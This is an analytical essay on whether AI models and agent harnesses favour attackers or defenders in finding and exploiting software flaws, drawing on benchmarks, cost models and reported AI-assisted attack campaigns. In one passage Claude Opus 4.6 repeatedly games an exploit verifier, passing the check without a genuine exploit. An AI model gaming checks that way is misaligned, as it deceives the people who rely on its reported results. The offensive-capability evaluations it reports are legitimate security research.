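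The argument starts from the advantages a software maker has over an intruder. The maker has the source code, the systems that build the program, tests that show whether a change breaks anything, and the authority to make the change. Attackers can read open-source code too, but they cannot change what everybody else installs. The maker can also search new code for flaws before release, when they have not yet endangered anyone.

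A fix also protects everyone who installs it from every attacker, including those who had found the flaw and kept quiet. An attacker's discovery therefore keeps its value only until somebody else reports the flaw. If the number of flaws is finite and defenders can find them cheaply, attackers should eventually run short of them.

Mozilla explains why cheap discovery would help defenders, who have to find every flaw. Its engineers used to accept that they could not remove every flaw, so they tried to make exploits too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Suppose a browser has 100 flaws and fuzzers can find 80 of them. An attacker can pay an expert for months to find one of the other 20, while the defender would have to pay to find all 20. If a machine can also find those 20, the attacker gains little from the expert's months of work. Mozilla has seen no type of flaw that a human expert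 can find but Mythos Preview cannot.

Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare language models to fuzzers in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They recall that people feared the first large-scale fuzzers would help attackers. The fuzzers did, but they are now a routine part of defence, and the researchers expect language models to follow the same path. The parallel is imperfect because a fuzzer only finds crashes, whereas Mythos Preview can often write the exploit as well. It can also analyse closed-source programs, which reduces the advantage of holding the source code.

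Anthropic sells the model and Mozilla was its partner, so both had reasons to be optimistic. But an outside study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), also supports optimism. It found that firms with early access disclosed many more flaws, with no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones.

This view depends on repairs reaching users in time. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier agrees with Mozilla, "Assuming the defenders can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". Firefox meets that condition unusually well because it has a full-time security team and can send users updates quickly, but the slower hospital in the earlier example does not meet it.

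The best objection is that AI speeds up discovery much more than it speeds up repair. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that attackers can use AI to shorten reconnaissance and the search for flaws, but that defenders' work is harder to shorten. They have to coordinate teams, check alerts and install patches without breaking services that people rely on. Operators of critical infrastructure often install patches only a few times a year, according to a survey that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites. Some devices will never receive a fix, such as the routers CyberScoop mentions, whose manufacturers went out of business long ago.

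During the delay, attackers can also learn from the patch. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google has found an AI tool that turns published patches into exploits. Publishing more patches therefore gives attackers more to study, and users who update late may end up worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

Checking reports takes time as well. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a model can write a plausible but false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to reject it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues reply that false reports are becoming less of a problem. By April 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI. Repairing real flaws also takes work, however.

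Tools may also never catch up with the flaws. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-written code might become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs might then grow more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a similar prediction by the researcher Andrew Lohn that AI will produce more software, and more complex software, for people to defend.

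*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay from Imperial College London, argues that defenders who only find and patch single bugs are "playing a losing game". It recommends that an agent also write down the rule the code should obey, as a check that stays in the program. In one project, checking such a rule revealed that a patch had fixed one place while about ten other parts of the program could still cause the same problem. This criticism of how defenders use agents leaves their other advantages intact. Only people with authority over the code can add such checks for everyone.

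### The case that the harness is secondary

Both arguments so far assume that better teams of agents matter a great deal. Different people have given two reasons to doubt this: a strong model can do for itself much of what a harness used to do for it, and most intruders don't need new flaws. If both are right, automatic harness design will have little effect on cyber risk, whichever side uses it.

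Carlini and colleagues give the clearest example of a strong model with a simple harness. They ran Mythos Preview inside Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding agent, and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model chose what to read, which possible vulnerabilities to investigate and how to test for them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* finds that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, a stage that an attacker cannot skip. ndurner (2026) quotes the internet company Cloudflare, which found that other leading models identified interesting bugs but went no further, while Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit. Cloudflare used the same harness for all of them, so the difference came from the model.

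Bajaj and colleagues report that about 31% of breaches start with a software flaw, which would mean that more than two-thirds start in some other way, such as with a stolen password. The 31% also includes flaws that already had a fix. A criminal who can buy a working password has little reason to look for zero-days in a browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI has so far mainly sped up or scaled existing methods of attack, including password theft, and has created few new ones.

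Of the two reasons, the claim about strong models matters more here, because it would make harness synthesis less important to both defenders and attackers. But the claim is easy to overstate. Carlini and colleagues' method needed less design than HPTSA, but it still added a good deal to Claude Code, which is itself a harness. They had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain flaws, gave each copy of the model a different file, and used another agent to check the reports.

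Cloudflare says its approach "centers on the harness, not the model," and its reason is scale. Searching a company's software may involve hundreds of investigations that must survive interruptions, avoid duplicates and refer to one another's results, and a better instruction to the model does not make that possible. This is compatible with Cloudflare's finding about Mythos Preview, because the model may determine how hard a flaw an agent can exploit even though the harness determines how much code a team can cover.

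The most serious objection is that a harness could be very important for an attacker without access to the best model, even if it is secondary for a company that has it. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested four models with better instructions and a map of the code. The three weaker models improved considerably, while the strongest hardly improved. This supports the claim that strong models need less help, but the weaker group included open-weight models, which developers cannot control.

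Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, gives another reason not to look only at the most powerful models. In a statement that ndurner quotes, he calls the focus on Mythos a distraction and says Mythos found none of the new flaws recently discovered in curl. He credits the many other good models and the people who know how to use them.

The point about passwords has a weakness too, because attackers' habits depend on current costs. If a new exploit becomes cheaper than a stolen password, some attackers will switch. Figures on past breaches show where most harm comes from today, but they cannot rule out such a change.

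### A dangerous transition and a safer end state

People who seem to disagree about who gains are often talking about different periods. In October 2025, for example, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) warned that agents could give attackers the advantage unless new kinds of AI-assisted defence arose. Six months later, Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders who can patch quickly. His *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* takes a deliberately optimistic view of the future but notes that governments and criminals already attack with AI. These statements are consistent because each depends on what defenders do.

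A simple calculation shows how the same technology can first help attackers and later help defenders. Suppose that a program has N flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find and fix each one first with probability d. If the two searches are independent, the average number of flaws that attackers can use is

N × a × (1 − d)

If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10% of them, attackers have on average 9 usable flaws that defenders missed. If better tools raise both rates to 50%, attackers have 25. At 90% the number is back to 9, and at 100% it is zero. When both sides improve equally, the danger is greatest while their tools are good but not thorough.

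Timing also changes the result. Attackers have 45 usable flaws if they reach 50% while defenders are still at 10%, but only 5 if the positions are reversed. The calculation is too simple, because it assumes that no new code adds flaws and that the searches are independent, although two sides with the same model would often find the same flaws. It also counts flaws rather than victims, and an attacker may need only one flaw. Still, it shows why someone can consistently expect cyber risk to rise over the next year and fall over the decade.

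Several of the writers above make separate predictions for the two periods:

| Source | During the transition | In the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Attackers could gain if AI developers release models carelessly | Defenders gain more |
| National Academies | Attackers probably gain | Defenders may gain, given sustained investment and coordination |
| Irregular Warfare Initiative | Attackers gain against organisations that adopt AI slowly | Defenders gain, especially large organisations |
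| Mozilla | The number of flaws can feel terrifying | Defenders find nearly all flaws and win |

Zhuo and colleagues are harder to place in the table. They regard attacks by AI agents as inevitable and do not promise that defenders will gain the advantage. They propose that defenders build offensive agents first, confine them to audited test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend.

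The long-term optimists, except perhaps Mozilla, all attach conditions that concern institutions more than technology. Carlini and colleagues rely on careful releases, the National Academies on investment, and Maschmeyer on adoption by small companies as well as large ones. The transition may also happen more than once. If each stronger model can find flaws that the last one missed, attackers and defenders will start again with a new set. Mozilla thinks this unlikely for software such as Firefox, which was designed in separate parts so that people could understand it. The prediction is less reassuring for old, unmaintained software, where d may stay near zero however good the tools become.

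### The four questions that divide the views

The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. How much does the harness add to the model? If it adds a lot, automatic design can give weaker models abilities that once required the best ones. If it adds little, the strength of the model matters more, and the three systems in the previous section change less than their results suggest.

2. Have attacks become cheaper? The case that attackers gain requires the cost of a whole successful attack to fall, including the exploit and the work of staying unnoticed. A cheaper search for flaws is not enough if the other steps remain expensive or if stolen passwords are cheaper still.

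3. Do fixes keep pace with discovery? The case that defenders gain requires repairs to reach the machines that people use before attackers exploit the flaws. A long list of discoveries would not show this, because a flaw that its maker has repaired may still be present in a hospital.

4. Can anyone limit access to these abilities? If they depend on a few restricted models, developers can give defenders a head start. If a good harness and an open-weight model are enough, the head start will be short. The National Academies expect limits on access to buy time but not to last, so their value depends on how much defenders can repair before the limits fail.

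## How much the harness adds to the model

To find out what a harness adds, an engineer can keep the model fixed and change the harness. To find out what the model adds, she can keep the harness fixed and change the model. If S(M, H, D) is again the score of model M with harness H on cases D, then

harness effect = S(M, H_new, D) / S(M, H_old, D)

model effect = S(M_new, H, D) / S(M_old, H, D)

A poor starting point makes the relative gain from a better harness or a better model look large. AgentFlow more than doubled its benchmark score, but it started far below a plain agent with the same model. Comparing this year's best model with one from 2024 would also exaggerate the effect of the model. The harness may therefore matter as much as the model for some models and tasks but not for others.

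### Twenty-four configurations on one codebase

In October 2026, Galea Curmi and Wilde published an experiment that varied both the model and the runner that operates it, such as OpenAI's Codex or a minimal open-source agent. They tested 24 model-and-runner configurations on a production program that passes requests from applications to language models. They call the program Conduit and keep its real name secret because some of its flaws still have no fix. Its source code was public, but no description of the flaws had been published for a model to recall. Each configuration searched the same 150 or so files twice.

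Every configuration used DeepSec, an open-source scanner that picks out risky-looking files by pattern matching and then has an agent investigate them. The same model then rechecks its findings in a separate session and drops those that fail. The researchers merged reports of the same underlying mistake, or root cause. They counted a new root cause only if a model from another family accepted it and a proof of concept worked on an isolated copy. Over the 48 runs, they confirmed 265 security root causes, 91 of them critical or high in severity.

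A plain count gives a minor leak the same weight as a complete takeover. The researchers therefore also calculated a severity-weighted yield:

yield = 5 × critical + 4 × high + 3 × medium + 2 × low

They measured false alarms with a false-report rate:

(FP + U + B) / (TP + FP + U + B)

TP (true positives) counts the findings that the review confirmed, and FP (false positives) counts those it rejected. U counts those it could not settle, and B counts those with a blocked proof of concept.

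Suppose a model submits 24 findings. The review confirms 18, rejects 3, cannot settle 2 and cannot test 1. The false-report rate is (3 + 2 + 1) / 24, or 25%. If the 18 confirmed flaws are 2 critical, 5 high, 10 medium and 1 low, the severity-weighted yield is (2 × 5) + (5 × 4) + (10 × 3) + (1 × 2) = 62.

An ordinary false-positive rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many harmless places the code contains. The researchers' rate is strict in counting unsettled findings as false, but lenient in leaving out everything the model dropped in its own recheck. In an audit of 24 runs, the models had kept 3,979 real defects, including ordinary bugs, and wrongly discarded another 455 during that recheck.

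With the same detailed instructions, the configurations differed by a factor of ten in how many confirmed security root causes they found per run. GLM-5.3 averaged 121, GPT-5.5 averaged 86.5, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite averaged 11.5. False-report rates ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%. Most of the spread in root causes came from the weaker half of the configurations. Among the 12 that found the most, the best found only 1.7 times as many as the twelfth. Newer models did not always find more. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 49.5, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 65. The configurations also used different runners, so these figures do not measure the models alone.

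### What better instructions and a map of the code added

To test the harness more cleanly, Galea Curmi and Wilde took four models and changed only what each one received when it investigated a file. The models were GPT-5.5, one of the strongest available; Composer-2.5, a strong, low-priced model; GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model; and Gemma-4-31B, a small open-weight model.

Each model first received a minimal prompt of a few sentences asking for a security review. It then received an engineered prompt, which adds guidance on types of flaw, severity and false alarms, along with program context, an automatically generated summary of how the program's functions call each other and where outside data enters. The table gives the average severity-weighted yield over two runs.

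| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt and context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 54 | 100.5 | +86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 118 | 160.5 | +36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 258.5 | 309 | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 305.5 | 311.5 | +2% |

The models that started lowest gained the most in percentage terms. Composer-2.5 almost caught up with GPT-5.5. Gemma nearly doubled its yield but still had only a third of what GPT-5.5 achieved with the minimal prompt. The better harness could make up for a small difference between models but not a large one.

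GPT-5.5's false-report rate did fall, from 10.0% to 5.3%. GLM-5.1's rose from 13.3% to 29.4%, and the other two models' rates barely changed. The researchers suggest that weaker models stop early and miss connections that the summary supplies, whereas a strong model works them out by itself. That explanation would fit the results, but the experiment did not test it.

The headline comparison changes the prompt and the context together, so it cannot show which one helped. The researchers also ran the engineered prompt without the context, and the average number of confirmed root causes supports a different conclusion.

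| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The prompt helped all four models, but adding the context helped only Gemma and made the other three find fewer flaws. With the prompt alone, GLM-5.1 gained 134%, Gemma 62%, Composer-2.5 26% and GPT-5.5 8%. Unlike the headline gains, these do not fall steadily as models get stronger. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, still gained least, but the mid-range GLM-5.1 gained far more than Gemma, the weakest.

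Two runs are too few to measure these effects precisely. With the full set of changes, the number of root causes GLM-5.1 found fell from 36 to 29 in the first run and rose from 25 to 55 in the second. GPT-5.5's average was unchanged because its count fell by ten in one run and rose by ten in the other. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore describe their numbers as approximate effect sizes.

Results from one codebase are also weak evidence about others. Conduit is a web service written in TypeScript, and a browser or an operating system has different kinds of flaws. In a small check on 21 known flaws in C and C++ projects, the context helped each model find one or two more (one more for both GPT-5.5 and Gemma). Differences this small could be due to chance, and the models may have seen these flaws in training.

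Even with the minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 still had much of the harness. DeepSec had already chosen the files, the runner supplied a loop and tools, and the model rechecked its findings. The 2% gain therefore means that GPT-5.5 needed little extra instruction, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done without the other parts of the harness.

A model must also be able to use what the harness provides. In one variant, the agents could query the map of the code at any time. GPT-5.5 did so in every batch of files where the tool was available, while Gemma did so in only 3 of 32 batches in each run. But GPT-5.5 found an average of 77.5 flaws with this tool, compared with 91 when it was given a ready-made summary.

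### Different models find different flaws

No configuration came close to finding all 265 root causes in Conduit. GLM-5.3 found the most, with 127 in its first run and 115 in its second. Since 82 appeared in both runs, it found 160 different ones, or 60.4%. Another 38, or 14.3%, were each found by only one model.

Part of GLM-5.3's shortfall comes from the number of attempts, because its two runs are compared with 48. Across the configurations, an average run recovered between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two runs. But some root causes were found by only one model, which suggests that the models also search differently. A harness that assigns several models to the same code can use those differences, which ten copies of one model cannot provide.

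### Strong models in simple harnesses

Some of the best evidence that the model matters comes from Anthropic's research team. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and the team then tested whether it could write exploits for them. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple set-up, in which the model had a virtual machine and a verifier that checked whether an exploit worked. The target was a stripped-down part of Firefox without some of the browser's normal protections.

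Opus 4.6 succeeded on two vulnerabilities in about 350 attempts. Five other Claude models were tested with the same set-up, and none succeeded. Two successes are not many, but because the set-up was the same, the difference came from the model. Mythos Preview later did much better, also with very short instructions.

The harness contained few instructions, but its verifier was important because without a reliable one, the researchers might have counted false successes. Opus 4.6 kept finding ways to pass the check without a genuine exploit, so the researchers had to strengthen it several times. They also varied the hints between attempts so that the model would look at different code.

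Opus 4.6 did worse when it had to judge code by reading alone. Ceka and colleagues cite an April 2026 report from a security company that the model struggled to tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. A strong model in a simple harness can try many ideas and use a test to eliminate the bad ones. Without such a test, the harness has to provide another way to catch mistakes.

### Nine models on the same exploitation tasks

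*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) compared nine models in the same harness. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the fix for each flaw, so the test measures how well it can exploit a known flaw, not whether it can find a new one. Ordinary code checks which of 16 steps the agent completes, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its choice. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt.

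The researchers then changed the harness in two ways. One variant added automatic reminders for the agent to submit its work, use its remaining turns carefully or continue when it stopped early. The other ran GPT-5.5 inside Codex. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws gave the agent partial control inside V8's sandbox and how many gave it full code execution.

| Model and harness | Partial control | Full code execution |
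|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, uniform harness | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, with reminders | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex | 20 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, uniform harness | 35 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview, with reminders | 37 | 16 |

None of the other seven models reached full code execution with either the uniform harness or the reminders. Lee and Brumley conclude that the model mattered much more than the harness, since Codex added one step on one flaw while the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview covered 18 flaws. That is a fair reading of the last column. In the middle column, however, Codex closed about a third of the gap between the two models and the reminders closed about two-fifths, so the harness helped much more with the intermediate steps than with the last ones. Codex also cost about a fifth as much.

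The same reminders did not suit every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count of flaws with partial control fell from 16 to 8 with the reminders, although failed connections to the model ended many of those runs early. Lee and Brumley advise against changing the model without also changing the reminders.

Both changes to the harness were modest. The reminders were generic, Codex is a general coding tool, and nobody had searched for a harness suited to these tasks. The results show that such changes could not raise GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview's level, but a specialised team of agents might have achieved more.

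Newer models have overtaken these scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to Epoch AI, the score is the average share of the benchmark's 16 steps that an agent reaches. Because the benchmark's flaws were public and Astra might have seen solutions in training, OpenAI also built a set of 20 newer V8 flaws, disclosed between June and August. Astra reached full code execution on these much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI tested Astra with the broader permissions it gives approved defenders, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do.

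A benchmark on which a model already scores 100% cannot show whether a better harness would help that model. Scores near the maximum can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI notes that several early comparisons made GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look closer than they were because both had nearly perfect scores on the tests used. Models still have room to improve on real software. Irregular found that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved.

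How much the model matters also depends on the task. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Similarly, many models did well at finding flaws in the experiments on Conduit, but one model was far ahead at exploiting flaws in ExploitBench.

Models of similar strength can be nearly interchangeable even for exploitation, at least on easier targets. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) tested the same team of agents with each of five models on a set of JavaScript flaws. The team produced between 212 exploits with GPT-4o and 254 with Qwen3-Max, a difference of about 20%. All five models came out within about a year of each other, and none specialised in security.

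### Whether the gains survive new tasks

Harness search can also overstate improvement, because it tries many designs and keeps the one that scores best. Suppose a search tests 20 designs on 20 tasks, and every design has a 50% chance of solving each task. The average design solves ten, but the best of the 20 will solve about 14 by luck. The search then appears to have raised the success rate from 50% to 70%, although the winning design is no better than the rest and will average ten on another 20 tasks.

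Ceka and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. In a study of harness evolution by Wang and others, when the search and the final test used the same tasks, most of the improvement disappeared on held-out tasks. HarnessDev (Wu and others, 2026) found that a harness can memorise the examples used in its development or fit the model that wrote it too closely. It can also improve one ability while making another worse in ways that are easy to miss.

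These findings cast the most doubt on AgentFlow's benchmark result, because its published accounts mention no held-out tasks. The gains from EvoHunt and MetaVul persisted on held-out cases, though most of MetaVul's were smaller there. Overfitting therefore explains only part of the apparent gains from harness search.

Gains from extra computation can also be mistaken for gains from better design, as Wang and others warn. The search for a harness may run hundreds of trials while the baseline gets one, and the finished harness may make the agent work longer on each case. Giving the old harness more attempts can narrow the gap considerably, as it did for the single agent compared with HPTSA.

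The results from Galea Curmi and Wilde allow a rough comparison between better instructions and simply running the agent again. With the engineered prompt, GPT-5.5 found 91 root causes in one run and 82 in the other, with 62 in common, so the two runs together found 111. The second run therefore added about 25 to the average run, whereas the engineered prompt had added only 6.5. The same calculation for the other models gives this:

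| Model | Gain from the engineered prompt | Gain from a second run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.5 | 24.5 |
| Composer-2.5 | 19.0 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.0 | 2.0 |

A second run helped the two stronger models more than the engineered prompt did, while the two weaker models gained more from the prompt. However, a second run roughly doubles the cost, whereas the engineered prompt raised the cost of a GPT-5.5 run by less than a tenth.

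The engineered prompt raised GLM-5.1's cost from about $13 per run to $71, which suggests that it made the agent work much longer. Five runs with the minimal prompt would have cost about the same, and nobody knows how many flaws they would have found together. Some of GLM-5.1's gain may therefore come from extra computation. Composer-2.5, by contrast, found 20% more flaws with the engineered prompt and context than with the minimal prompt, at a slightly lower cost per run. The costs are only a rough guide to computation because they combine actual charges with estimates.

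MetaVul gives clearer evidence of the harness's effect. Its detector makes one fresh model call per function under both the old and the new harness, so repeated attempts cannot explain the improvement on held-out pairs, although a longer answer within that call still could.

### Which models and users gain most

The harness matters most to people looking for flaws with a capable model that isn't one of the best. GLM-5.1 found 38% as many root causes as GPT-5.5 when both had the minimal prompt, and 83% as many when both had the engineered prompt. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so both a small software company and a criminal could benefit from that improvement. An evaluator who tests such a model only in a plain harness may badly underestimate what it can do.

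A harness seems unable to make up for a model below some minimum level of ability. Gemma's best average was 25.5 root causes, fewer than GLM-5.1 found with the minimal prompt. Someone using a model this small would probably gain more from switching to a stronger model than from improving the harness further.

The model matters more for exploiting well-protected software. AgentFlow found its ten Chrome flaws with Kimi K2.5. In the uniform ExploitBench harness, the newer Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 of the 41 flaws but did not gain partial control with any of them. With reminders, it gained partial control with three. So in spring 2026, a good harness around an open-weight model could already find serious flaws in a browser, but there was much less evidence that it could exploit them. Stronger open-weight models may close that gap.

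Companies with access to the best models can still benefit from a better harness, mainly through fewer false reports, lower costs and wider coverage of their code. On Conduit, GPT-5.5 found more flaws with a second run than with better instructions. Companies also have to keep the harness suited to the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde mention that the security company XBOW had to rewrite its instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 before it saw the model's full benefit. If each new model needs its own adjustments, automatic search may be most useful for making them each time, even where a single search adds only a few points.

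## Whether attacks have become cheaper

If automatic search can fit a harness to each new model, an attacker no longer has to pay an engineer to do it. Whether this saving is significant depends on the attacker's other costs.

### The cost of one confirmed flaw

Suppose that someone designs a harness for F dollars and runs it on N programs, at a cost of r per program. Each program yields y confirmed flaws on average. Somebody also has to check the agents' reports, at a cost of c per report, and only a share q of the reports are real. Getting N·y confirmed flaws therefore means checking N·y/q reports, and the total cost is

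F + N·r + c·N·y/q

Dividing this by the number of confirmed flaws gives

cost per confirmed flaw = F/(N·y) + r/y + c/q

The terms are, in order, the costs of designing the harness, running it, and checking its findings.

This is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the numbers are. In an invented example, the agents find one real flaw in every two programs (y = 0.5), a run costs $200, an expert charges $300 to check a report, and a quarter of the reports are real. Running the agents then costs $400 per confirmed flaw. Checking adds $1,200 per confirmed flaw, because the expert checks four reports on average for each real one. Designing the harness costs $50,000 if an engineer does it, or $5,000 if an automatic search does.

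| Programs examined | Cost of design | Design, per flaw | Running, per flaw | Checking, per flaw | Total per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $400 | $1,200 | $11,600 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $400 | $1,200 | $2,600 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $100 | $400 | $1,200 | $1,700 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $10 | $400 | $1,200 | $1,610 |

Automatic design cuts the cost per flaw by 78% for someone who examines ten programs, but by only 5% for someone who examines a thousand. It therefore matters most to small users, such as a company with a few products or a criminal working alone. A large security firm or government agency can already spread an engineer's fee over many programs.

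At the larger scale, most of the cost is checking reports. If half the reports were real instead of a quarter, the cost per flaw would fall by $600, compared with the $90 saved by cheaper design. A better harness can also reduce false reports. EvoHunt's playbook for GPT-5.4 cut their share in a sample from 29% to none, which at $300 per check would lower the cost of checking from about $425 per flaw to about $300. For a large user, the quality of an automatically designed harness may be worth more than the engineer's fee it saves.

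Running costs can be very low. In the Conduit experiment, a run of GLM-5.1 with the engineered prompt cost roughly a dollar for each root cause it found, less than a few minutes of an expert's time. Conduit had many flaws, though, and the same run on a program with fewer would cost more per flaw.

The identity also doesn't show who bears each cost. A maintainer may have to check reports from other people's agents, so one person may save money on discovery while another pays for checking.

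### From a flaw to an attack

After confirming a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit for it, and the attempt often fails. In *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, agents start with an input that triggers a flaw and try to turn it into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. Newer models would probably do better, but even with a high success rate, attackers would still have to pay for the later steps of an attack.

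At $1,610 per flaw, the figure in the last row of the table, an attacker who could exploit one flaw in six would spend about $9,700 to find a usable one, before counting the work of writing the exploit. An attacker who uses a flaw that somebody else has already published spends almost nothing on discovery, however the harness was designed.

So finding new flaws could become cheaper without any change in attacks. Records of what attackers have done are better evidence. The largest public record in 2026 was Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which had editions in May, September and November. The group tracks hackers for Google and draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Google makes AI models and sells protection against attacks, so it is not neutral, but few others can see as much of what attackers do.

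### A zero-day that criminals planned to use in May

In the May report, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit targeted a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web browser. Well-known criminal groups were planning together to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

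The flaw was a zero-day that let an intruder get past the second step of a two-step login. The intruder still needed a valid username and password for the first step, so the flaw made stolen passwords more useful.

Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but it did not think the model was its own Gemini. Its evidence was the exploit script, which had many explanatory comments, the tidy format of a textbook example, and a severity score that did not exist anywhere else.

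These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also points to the kind of flaw, which was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Language models are good at noticing such flaws, but human auditors are too.

Google does not describe a harness in this case. The criminals may have used a team of agents, a single agent or an ordinary chat window, and the script would look much the same.

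The same report has clearer examples of attackers using agents, though not on zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a hacking group linked to North Korea send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test proofs of concept. It also saw a suspected Chinese group use two ready-made agent frameworks, one of them a team of agents, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. Other attackers experimented with a public add-on for a coding agent that contains a digest of more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports. The add-on resembles EvoHunt's playbooks, but nothing in Google's description suggests that a search had tested and revised it.

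### Credential theft in under six hours

The September report describes an intrusion from the second quarter of the year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker who probably wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of agents there. The agents collected thousands of other organisations' login credentials and dealt with errors themselves as they worked. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* adds that planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours.

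Of the attacks in Google's reports, this one comes closest to using automatic design. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions, so a model helped build the harness. But none of the accounts mentions a search over designs like AgentFlow's or MetaVul's, and the agents followed playbooks prepared before the campaign started.

This difference may not affect the attacker's budget much. Even without any search, the cost would have fallen from an engineer's fee of $50,000 to a few hours of one person's time. The result only had to be good enough for a simple job.

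The attack was simple in that it used known methods. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the case important for its speed and independence rather than for any new technique. No account mentions a zero-day. The evidence that the attacker used AI is more direct than in May, because Google could describe the agents' instructions and playbooks, which suggests that Mandiant's investigators had recovered them.

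SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* says that AI lets attackers work on a scale more typical of government-backed groups. That fairly describes the number of credentials, but it doesn't mean the same attacker could break into a well-guarded ministry and stay there for a year, as such groups also do.

Credentials also suit automation because a program can check whether a password works, so no expert has to. Google found another system, on a server that its operator had left open, that could sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, according to CyberInsider. Automated checking nearly eliminates the largest cost in the invented example. This may be part of why attackers automated the theft of credentials before the search for new flaws.

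Some attackers also avoid the running cost. In April, one used a stolen access token to run powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense. Others get access to commercial models by abusing free trials.

As of September, Google had not seen any attacker use a system that automates the whole process of finding a zero-day and exploiting it against a real target. One espionage group with suspected links to China had tried to design an agent framework for the early steps of an intrusion, but had not succeeded in building it.

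### Ready-made frameworks in October

Between Google's September and November reports, other companies described attacks that used agents on a larger scale. The best documented involves ARTEX, a framework for testing network security. Its main agent assigns work to planners and workers, which record what they learn in a shared store. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CrowdStrike. A Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October. Over the next 11 days, a single copy of the control program targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, or about 18 a day.

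CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke in and kept operating at nine of them, fewer than one in twenty. The true number may be higher, because CrowdStrike can count only the intrusions it sees.

The framework ran mostly on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of 30 cents per million tokens, that would cost $420, not counting the worker agents or the text the models wrote. This is a small sum for an espionage group, and a skilled employee could easily cost more per day.

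People were still involved, however. Recovered transcripts show an operator giving instructions at decision points and, in at least one case, supplying stolen material from earlier leaks. The techniques were familiar. CrowdStrike could read the exchanges between the operator and the agents, so it did not have to guess from the style of a script that a model was involved.

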